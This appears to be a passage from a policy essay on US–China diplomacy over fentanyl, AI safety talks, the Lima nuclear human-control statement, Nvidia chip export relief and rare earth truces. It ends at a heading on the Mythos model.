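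Trump and Xi made a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The US fentanyl tariff on Chinese goods fell from 20 to 10 percent on 10 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Formalizes Fentanyl, Reciprocal Tariff Cuts in Xi Deal* (2025). That month China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. NTD's *US Reduces Fentanyl Tariff on China to 10 Percent After Trump–Xi Talks* reported that Trump's order required two departments to monitor China's compliance and allowed him to change the rate if China fell short. The tariff cut was part of a wider trade truce that included rare earths and soybeans, so it is unclear exactly what China gave in return for it.

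The United States lost this leverage on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs, which struck down the fentanyl tariff (summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray, 2026). China continued to cooperate, which suggests that tariff relief was not its only motive. It added three chemicals to the list in May and two in September, for a total of 18, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026). In August its police arrested 21 people in a case they worked on with the FBI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

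Both additions to the list came within days of a Trump–Xi summit. China still had things to gain from those meetings, such as a proposed deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side. So the cooperation continued after one particular reward was gone, but it has not yet been tested during a period of bad relations.

### Did the concessions buy cooperation or teach China to withhold it?

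One reading of these years is that small, specific and reversible concessions work. The 2023 exchange fits this reading well. The United States lifted restrictions on a single institute, a minor concession, and China reopened a channel it had closed for 15 months. The concession was also easier to reverse than to make, because the committee that runs the Entity List can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

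Critics drew the opposite lesson. Senator Blackburn's office published a letter accusing the administration of handing the Chinese Communist Party a victory. On this view, the United States made a concession in 2023 to regain cooperation that China had provided without one until August 2022, and China learned that it could win concessions by suspending cooperation. William Barr, who had negotiated the 2019 controls as attorney general, told Congress that the United States could no longer count on China's goodwill, according to The Star's *China is subsidising global fentanyl supply, says report by US congressional panel* (2024).

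The order of events counts against the critics. Wang Yi made his warning in 2021 and China carried it out in 2022, so China was already tying cooperation to other disputes before the United States made any concession in the 2023 exchange. If China had concluded that suspending drug cooperation won concessions, the obvious time to do it again was early 2025, when Trump imposed the tariff. Instead, China protested and kept adding controls. Trump came closer to the behaviour the critics describe, since he imposed a penalty and then lifted half of it in return for concessions.

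Chinese officials could more reasonably conclude that threatening to withhold a summit works. In September 2026 China told the United States that it would cancel Xi's visit to Washington if new arms sales to Taiwan went ahead first (The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, 2026). Trump badly wanted the meeting before the November elections, and had already called the sales "a very good negotiating chip". Days after the summit, a $14 billion package was still stalled (Wu, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*, 2026). The threat may not have caused the delay, because in May the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) had already described Trump as holding back on Taiwan and on new export controls for the sake of stability.

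On balance, the drug record supports the first reading, although the United States traded concessions for Chinese activity whose results it could not verify. The second reading fits better when an American president visibly wants a meeting more than China does.

### AI talks in a crisis over Taiwan

If the first reading is right, a Taiwan crisis would probably still interrupt AI talks. China suspended drug cooperation in 2022 even though it was useful to both countries. But the talks should be easy to restart afterwards, perhaps with another narrow concession such as removing one research institute from the Entity List. The United States could also hold in reserve a benefit that China would lose by walking out.

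If the second reading is right, China would cut off AI talks early, because American officials have shown how much they want them, and then ask for more in return for resuming them. It would ask for even more after an alarming AI incident, since the United States would need the channel more. Drug cooperation was easy for China to suspend partly because the people dying were American, and China would have less reason to treat AI talks the same way if its leaders came to fear the technology for their own sake.

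Delay would do more harm in AI than it did in drug control. During a freeze as long as the one that ended in November 2023, developers would release several generations of models, and each side would know less about the other's precautions.

In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel for such moments, but China has been slow to respond in past crises. War on the Rocks recounts that Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer. If an AI model attacked a power grid or a bank during a standoff over Taiwan, the attack could look deliberate, and Chinese officials might leave the line unanswered while they waited for instructions from their leaders.

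Some Chinese scholars want to protect AI safety from this pattern. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, which is close to what Kerry asked for on climate in 2021. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to form a habit of talking before an emergency. The drug working group offers some support for this idea, because it kept operating through the 2024 arms sales and the 2025 tariffs, when its officials had regular cases to discuss. However, it has not faced a shock as large as Pelosi's visit.

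## The talks of 2024: Geneva and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi's November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, which restarted drug cooperation, also led to the first official AI talks between the United States and China. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders affirmed the need to improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks among the summit's results. Xi also complained that American export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and he asked for "tangible steps" to lift sanctions. Neither account presents the AI talks as conditional on that request.

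Unofficial and official contacts had both prepared the agreement. Scholars and former officials from the two countries had been meeting in Track II dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. One participant told DefenseScoop (2024) that these meetings made officials comfortable enough with a complicated subject to recommend it to their leaders. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that he and his Chinese counterpart had put the proposal to the two presidents. Arranging the talks took another six months. Antony Blinken and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold them (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

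### Two delegations with different agendas

The delegations met at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the chip controls. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

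Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and were not seeking any particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which meant that the United States would not negotiate over export controls.

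The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China also hoped to gain insight and influence from such discussions and to show that it was a responsible power. It could achieve much of this simply by attending.

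Accounts of the talks differ. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, for its 2026 article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. People familiar with the talks told The Economist, for *MAD problem* (2026), that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

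The evidence suggests that China complained about chips during the talks but did not refuse to discuss AI safety because of them. An outright refusal would have been clear issue linkage, and complaints are a much weaker form of it. Both governments said afterwards that they had exchanged views on AI risk, and The Japan Times reported that month that both had stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmare scenarios such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Sullivan, who had good reason to be disappointed, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but maintains that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work (Sullivan 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). The harsher accounts appeared two years later and rely on unnamed sources. Perhaps the Chinese refused to go into detail, and some Americans remembered this as a refusal to talk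 at all.

### The two readouts

The governments issued no joint statement, so each published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" exchange about safety and risk management. It added that the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by China. It presented open lines of communication on AI risk as part of managing competition responsibly.

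In its account, published in English through CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese government described the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive". It said its officials had repeated its call to govern AI mainly through the UN and had set out their "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" (the newsletter Geopolitechs translated the last word more mildly, as "pressure"). It also said both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

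In describing the talks, the White House left out China's complaint about export controls, and China left out the US complaint about misuse of AI. Readers in each country could conclude that only their own side had complained. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons, although the State Department had been urging China to promise that humans would always decide whether to use them.

A week after Geneva, Manoj Harjani proposed that same promise as the next subject for the talks. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, he called the matter urgent because China's arsenal had grown from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500. He also expected export controls to remain contentious in any later round.

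### Why China was suspicious

Sullivan gave his fullest explanation of China's behaviour to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He did not think Xi and Wang Yi were insincere. In private both seemed convinced that the technology required some cooperation, and they authorised the talks. But they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

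Sullivan thought this was partly because the two countries were building AI for different purposes. American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, while China was concentrating on using AI in its economy. Chinese officials therefore found it rather abstract to talk about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

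Tong Zhao adds a historical reason in *MAD problem*. Because foreign powers imposed what China calls "unequal treaties" on it in the nineteenth century, its strategists remain wary of agreements with a technologically superior country. They fear such a deal would slow China's development or keep it permanently in second place. The United States was very likely to arouse that fear by offering to discuss limits on advanced AI while restricting China's access to the chips needed to build it.

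Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, is less inclined to believe that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its dangers. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leaders of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about lacking computing power. He thinks China trailed because it could not keep up, not by choice. The newspaper noted an older American suspicion that China claims to be backward in negotiations to win better terms, as many in Washington now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

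These explanations imply different effects from easing chip controls in 2024. If Sullivan is right, it would have removed a grievance without making Chinese officials care about losing control of AI. They might have talked longer and more politely, but with little to contribute. If Remler is right, China understood the danger and had something to offer, so easing the controls might have led to a more serious discussion. The United States made no offer that could have shown which explanation is right. Singer, who opposes trading chips for safety, says it rejected such a trade in 2024.

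### From Seoul to Lima

In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human involved in any use of its nuclear weapons. China's military had not matched that pledge before the Geneva talks, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security pointed out in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). In September 2024 China attended a conference on military AI in Seoul but did not sign the non-binding "blueprint for action" that about 60 of some 100 countries adopted there. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

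Biden met Xi for the last time as president on 16 November 2024, at a regional summit in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's readout has almost the same sentence, but uses "stressed" where the American text uses "affirmed". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

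The presidents agreed on a sentence, and each government put it in its own summary of the meeting. People often call this a joint statement, and it does reach the second of the four levels of engagement, but the presidents did not sign a common text. The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but it appears in the passage on AI in both summaries. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, makes the meaning explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI".

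The rest of the two passages matches less well. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both texts side by side. In the American version, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese version has neither line, but says the two presidents supported international cooperation and "AI for good and for all". China was willing to tell its own public about human control of nuclear weapons, but apparently not about a general commitment to AI safety or any restraint on other military uses.

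Agreeing on the sentence took about a year ("more than a year" in Sullivan's essay, "nearly a year" in his PBS interview), which is surprisingly long for such a modest principle. Sullivan attributes the delay to China's general distrust of American proposals to reduce risk and to Russia's earlier opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing to the sentence with the United States alone, China would be publicly taking a different position from Russia, its closest major partner.

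### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and little else. Suppose an AI system analyses radar data, concludes that enemy missiles are coming, and recommends a launch within six minutes. A president who accepts the recommendation has made the decision, but he may not really have been in control, because he had no time to check whether the system was wrong. The two governments did not define "human control" or specify whether it extends to early warning, targeting or the preparation of options. The Seoul text, which referred to all actions, came closer to covering these stages.

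The presidents also did not agree on a way to verify compliance. Inspectors would need to see how each country transmits launch orders and which software handles them, and these are among each government's most closely guarded secrets. The statement does not cover conventional missiles, drones or cyber weapons.

Sullivan presented the Lima statement as a first step. He told reporters there that "you need to start somewhere" and that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He was concerned about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field.

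### Agreement without relief on chips

The United States gave China no known relief on chips in return. At Lima, Xi attacked the policy of "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small set of technologies, and Biden defended it. Sullivan said afterwards that the administration would keep the controls until its term ended and would urge Donald Trump's team to do the same. The arms control talks that China had suspended over Taiwan still had not resumed. So China agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons while two of its main complaints against the United States, over chips and Taiwan, were unresolved.

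China probably accepted the Lima sentence mainly because it was narrow. At Geneva the Americans had wanted to discuss the full range of AI risks, which for Chinese officials meant an open-ended conversation about capabilities they were still trying to build. At Lima they only had to accept one principle about one decision. China's refusal in Seoul supports this explanation, since the wording it rejected there was broader than the wording it accepted ten weeks later. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Seoul text came out of a large conference in a country allied to the United States, whereas in Lima China was dealing with the United States as an equal, which is how Xi likes to present the relationship. When a reporter asked Sullivan how China's position had changed since Seoul, he declined to explain.

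The promise was also easy to make. It did not slow any Chinese laboratory or open any facility to foreigners, and it required no visible change in what either country was doing. It applied equally to both countries, so it could not lock China into second place. The United States already had its 2022 pledge and had put a similar rule in a national security memo the month before Lima, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted. China had made no such pledge, but Xi had an obvious reason to want human control, since a machine able to launch China's missiles would take that decision away from him.

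The effect of the presidents' personal attention is harder to assess. Mid-level officials ran the Geneva talks, while the Lima sentence was ready for the two leaders' final meeting, with the usual pressure to announce something. China had made concessions for summits before, such as dropping its nuclear deals with Iran in time for Jiang Zemin's state visit in 1997. But Biden and Xi had also discussed AI in person at Woodside, and Sullivan said that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside." A summit may help complete a nearly finished negotiation without being able to replace one. The timing could also have mattered because Trump had just won the election and was threatening tariffs of 60 percent. China's readout emphasised a smooth transition, and a small agreement on a serious subject let Xi show the next administration that it could negotiate with China, while conceding little.

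Sceptics have a good reply, which is that a promise proves very little if it requires no sacrifice. Scharre had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" six months before the two presidents agreed to it. If China gave up nothing that it wanted, its agreement is no evidence of what it would demand for giving up something valuable. Sullivan answers in his essay that with the Chinese government there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit", though on television he described the same agreement as "relatively low hanging fruit". He has a point about the politics. China held out for about a year, refused a similar text in Seoul and then accepted some awkwardness with Russia, so agreeing must have required some sacrifice. But that diplomatic sacrifice was small compared with accepting a limit on training AI models.

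The sceptics are therefore right about the higher levels of engagement. The Lima statement is good evidence that China will agree to some statements on AI risk without chip relief, but almost no evidence about whether it would exchange technical information or admit inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators took a year to agree on one sentence that changed nobody's plans, so a commitment that limited what Chinese companies could build would presumably take much longer.

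Continuing the dialogue would have been a better test, but the United States did not pursue it. Sullivan says in the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to keep the talks going, but the team was not particularly interested. Geopolitechs likewise describes the American government as lukewarm about AI safety talks after Trump returned to office, when the two countries' real negotiations over AI were about chips.

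## Chip sales in 2025 and 2026: relief without safety terms

At Geneva the Biden administration refused to negotiate over export controls, but Donald Trump made them part of his trade negotiations with China in his second term. Between July 2025 and January 2026 he allowed Nvidia to sell China two chips that American rules had barred, first the weak H20 and then the much stronger H200. If easing chip controls is enough to draw China into cooperation on AI safety, the effect should have appeared in the following months.

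### The H20, barred and allowed again

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers and kept its performance below the limits the United States set in October 2023. The Trump administration barred its sale to China anyway in April 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arrived in Beijing shortly afterwards (Tam and Tam, 2025, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*). By June he was leaving China out of the company's financial forecasts. Fortune (2025) noted that the United States might loosen the controls in a trade deal in exchange for better access to rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates.

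The administration reversed the ban in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had made the H20 part of its deal to get rare-earth magnets from China. In August Trump added a condition, and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The United States did not ask for anything on AI safety in return.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in late October 2025. That month Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

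### The H200, licensed but scarce

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, and in December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. On paper, the H200 does AI calculations more than six times as fast as the H20. Nvidia's newer and better Blackwell chips remained barred from direct export to China, as Quaggin (2026) noted in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

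In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to review license applications to export H200 chips to China case by case. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States before sending them to China. In the United States, an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. This route raises money without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids. The January rule also capped China's supply at half the volume Nvidia sells to American customers and required buyers to keep the chips away from military users.

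By May, after months of issuing licences, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, so the shortage did not come from reluctance on his part.

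Deliveries then picked up for one quarter. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, and on 16 November the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. The US government had not withdrawn the H200 policy, so the relief formally remained in place after the shipments stopped.

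### Why China held back

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 while China tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was "probably many years behind".

Bessent was right that purchases were low, but his phrase "the Chinese" does not distinguish Chinese companies from their government. The companies were short of computing power and wanted the chips. The obstacle in late 2026 was mostly the government's control of imports. Early in November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. The stored chips were probably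 not yet counted in Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales, which would otherwise come to no more than $4,000 a chip. An H200 sells for several times that.

The Chinese government said it objected on security grounds. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator cited a proposal in the US Congress to make exported chips report their location. Chinese authorities then warned state-linked companies not to buy Nvidia products, according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. Routing the H200 through an American laboratory gave officials another reason to worry about tampering.

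It is hard to know how sincere these complaints are. A government that expects a crisis with the United States over Taiwan has good reason to fear chips that could be switched off remotely. But the complaints also protect Chinese chipmakers from a better competitor, and the government let some H200s in, which it probably would not have done if it thought every one was compromised.

American officials had also given China a commercial reason to refuse. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Software written for Nvidia chips does not run easily on Huawei's, so each large purchase makes it more expensive to switch later. By the time Trump agreed to the H200 sales, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestically designed chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in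 China* (2026), an Associated Press article.

### How much China can make for itself

Estimates of Chinese chip supply vary with what the analyst counts. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted 1.016 million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, most of them from Chinese makers. That count leaves out graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kessler was estimating one company's output of advanced chips, while IDC's count covers many companies and does not show how powerful each chip is.

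Market shares also support this. Chinese-designed chips had about 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put them above half by July 2026. IDC estimated Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent for the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Huawei and Cambricon were likely to dominate the market for AI servers.

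IDC's figure of 34 percent for Nvidia's share in the first half of the year is hard to reconcile with Huang's figure of zero. Kessler was still calling H200 shipments "trivial" in July, so Nvidia's share must have come mainly from other chips, whether older models, existing stock or products that reached China by other routes. A figure of zero also supported Huang's argument at the time that export controls had ruined his business.

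Despite China's progress elsewhere, Nvidia still leads in the most advanced training, as Li's title indicates. This part of the market matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents found over $3 billion of computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026). The buyers included universities and projects backed by local governments. The total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never be carried out, so it overstates spending on chips. Still, it shows that official discouragement had not ended demand, even among public bodies.

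### Rare earths and the truce

China also had a supply it could withhold, because it refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require a licence for each export of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Licensing lets officials slow one country's supply without announcing a ban. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough magnets.

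The United States replied that month by restricting the software that Chinese engineers use to design chips. China then agreed to speed up rare earth licences, and in early July the United States lifted the software restrictions. It allowed sales of the H20 less than two weeks later.

The cycle repeated on a larger scale in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one. On 9 October China announced its broadest rare earth controls yet, adding five more elements, processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials. The controls also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used this method for chips. China had previously denounced such rules as "long-arm jurisdiction". Trump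 threatened additional tariffs of 100 percent.

At Busan, the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and halved its fentanyl tariff, and China suspended the October controls for a year. But China kept the licensing requirement it had imposed in April, which had already worked.

The pause was due to lapse on 10 November 2026. Trump and Xi had agreed at meetings earlier that year to prolong the truce (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the two governments formalised the agreement on 9 November (Fitzgerald 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). China's commerce ministry extended its pause only to 10 January 2027 and gave no explanation, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift called the short extension a reminder of "who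 holds the switch". China also extended a separate suspension of restrictions on sending gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would have to decide what came next.

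The truce also led the United States to hold back on new restrictions. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. In June, Reuters reported that the department was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. This restraint may have been worth more to China than access to the H200, because China didn't have to buy anything or depend on American chips to benefit from it.

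### Whether any of it was tied to AI safety

None of the known terms of these decisions concerned AI safety. The United States asked for money, a protected chip supply for its own customers, tests of the chips and assurances about military use. It did not ask Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or publish the results. It also did not ask the Chinese government for a channel for communicating about incidents or an exchange of technical information before the licences were issued. China gave access to minerals in return.

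One could still argue for an indirect link. The chip decisions helped calm relations, which made the 2026 summits possible, and at the first of them, in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue. In the 1990s, too, China's restraint on weapons exports depended as much on its overall relationship with the United States as on particular rewards.

However, the timing makes chips unlikely to be the cause. China had not received any H200s when it agreed to the dialogue in May, and the Chinese government went on to block most of those that Nvidia was ready to deliver. A government that wanted chips in exchange for cooperation would have been more eager to accept them. The tariff cuts and the pause in new Entity List additions are more likely to have improved relations.

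These months also do not show that a bargain of chips for safety would fail, because the United States never offered one. Unconditional relief produced little safety cooperation, but China had no reason to think that anyone expected any in return. A fair test would need an American official to name a specific step, such as sharing safety evaluation results, and withhold the licences until China took it.

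### Using the same concession twice

Once the United States has granted relief to settle a trade dispute, it has less to offer for anything else. China already had permission to buy the H200 when the two governments began planning their AI dialogue, so American negotiators could not offer that permission as a reward for progress.

Trump's record suggests an exception. He barred the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, which let him trade away a restriction he had imposed only three months earlier. He could do the same with the H200 by revoking the licences and offering to restore them in return for a safety commitment. Nvidia's halt in November might make this easier, because there were no deliveries left to interrupt.

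But taking relief back now would be much riskier than imposing a new restriction was in early 2025. China could respond by letting its pause on rare earth controls lapse, and it could reasonably complain that the United States was demanding a second concession for the same relief. Chinese officials might also conclude that a safety agreement would last no longer than the trade deal. Trump seems to see the danger. In November he suggested that Lutnick, to avoid a "blow up" with China, might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

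The United States therefore has two ways to get safety terms without breaking the truce. It can attach them to relief it has not yet given, such as access to Blackwell chips, or it can raise them when the truce comes up for renewal. Blackwell access would appeal more to China but would also be more dangerous, since it would give Chinese developers much more computing power whatever they promised about using it carefully. A renewal would require the United States to give up less, but China would make its own demands and could use its control of rare earths as leverage.

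### A concession that loses value

Access to Nvidia's H200 chips might have been a valuable concession to China in 2023, but by 2026 the Chinese government was turning most of them away. An undated comment in the trade publication All About Industries argued that China could deprive the United States of important leverage simply by no longer buying Nvidia chips. On this view, relief from export controls will lose its bargaining value, so a government that wants to trade it for safety commitments should do so soon.

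The evidence that US chip concessions will lose value over time is mixed. Chinese chips are taking a growing share of the market, but the companies that train the most capable models, and many local projects, still prefer Nvidia. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, access to good American chips will remain valuable into the 2030s. Nvidia's best chips also keep improving, so a concession on the newest ones might not lose value at all.

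The decline is clearer for the chips that the United States is willing to sell to China. These are second-tier products, which Huawei and its competitors can hope to match first. To keep its offer equally attractive, the United States would have to sell better chips every year or two, and each step would give away more of the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

Chips may also be worth less to the Chinese government, which negotiates on AI safety, than to Chinese companies. ByteDance might pay a great deal for another 100,000 H200s, but the government weighs faster AI development now against dependence on a rival later. Its behaviour since July 2025 suggests that it places fairly little value on chips that the United States can cut off again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. The Chinese government might be more interested in a guaranteed supply for several years than in a better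 chip on uncertain terms.

Loopholes further lower the value of relief. Permission to import the H200 was worth less to a Chinese company that could rent more powerful Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre. Strict enforcement would therefore make the controls more effective and relief more valuable, although China would probably see the enforcement as a hostile act.

### What Congress might take away

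Many members of Congress think a president should not be able to trade away these controls at all. Meeks accused Trump of turning them into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". Several bills would limit what he can offer.

The bluntest of them is the SAFE Chips Act, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced in December 2025, days before Trump announced the H200 decision. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy. Another group of proposals would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, much as it reviews large arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in January 2026. Such review is a weak limit, because blocking a sale would require both houses to pass a resolution that the president could veto, and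 Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

The other bills affect bargaining less directly. The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would let the government restrict renting chips as well as selling them. Tang reports that senators also want the Commerce Department to track AI chips to prevent their diversion, and to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Chip tracking would make smuggling harder, but it would also confirm the suspicion that Chinese regulators voiced about the H20.

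If Congress removes the president's power to grant relief, American negotiators cannot offer chips in exchange for safety commitments. If Congress only makes relief harder to grant, it could help them secure those commitments. The 1985 nuclear agreement with China is a precedent. The certification that Congress required delayed American reactor sales for more than a decade, but it also gave the Clinton administration a specific demand that it could not waive just to make a summit go smoothly, and in 1997 China dropped its nuclear deals with Iran.

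Congress could write a similar condition for chips, allowing a president to license a more advanced chip only after certifying that China had taken a defined safety step. None of the bills that Tang describes would do this. They are designed to prevent relief as a danger, not to trade it for something from China. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control of Congress in early January, about a week before the rare earth truce expires.

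## The hacking-capable models of 2026 and the gap between American and Chinese AI

The US eased its chip controls without attaching safety terms, and China offered little cooperation on safety in response. But in May 2026 the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI risk. Five weeks earlier, on 7 April, the American company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In a statement quoted in Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the company said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but it let a group of mostly American companies use it to repair their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

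### What Mythos changed in Washington and Beijing

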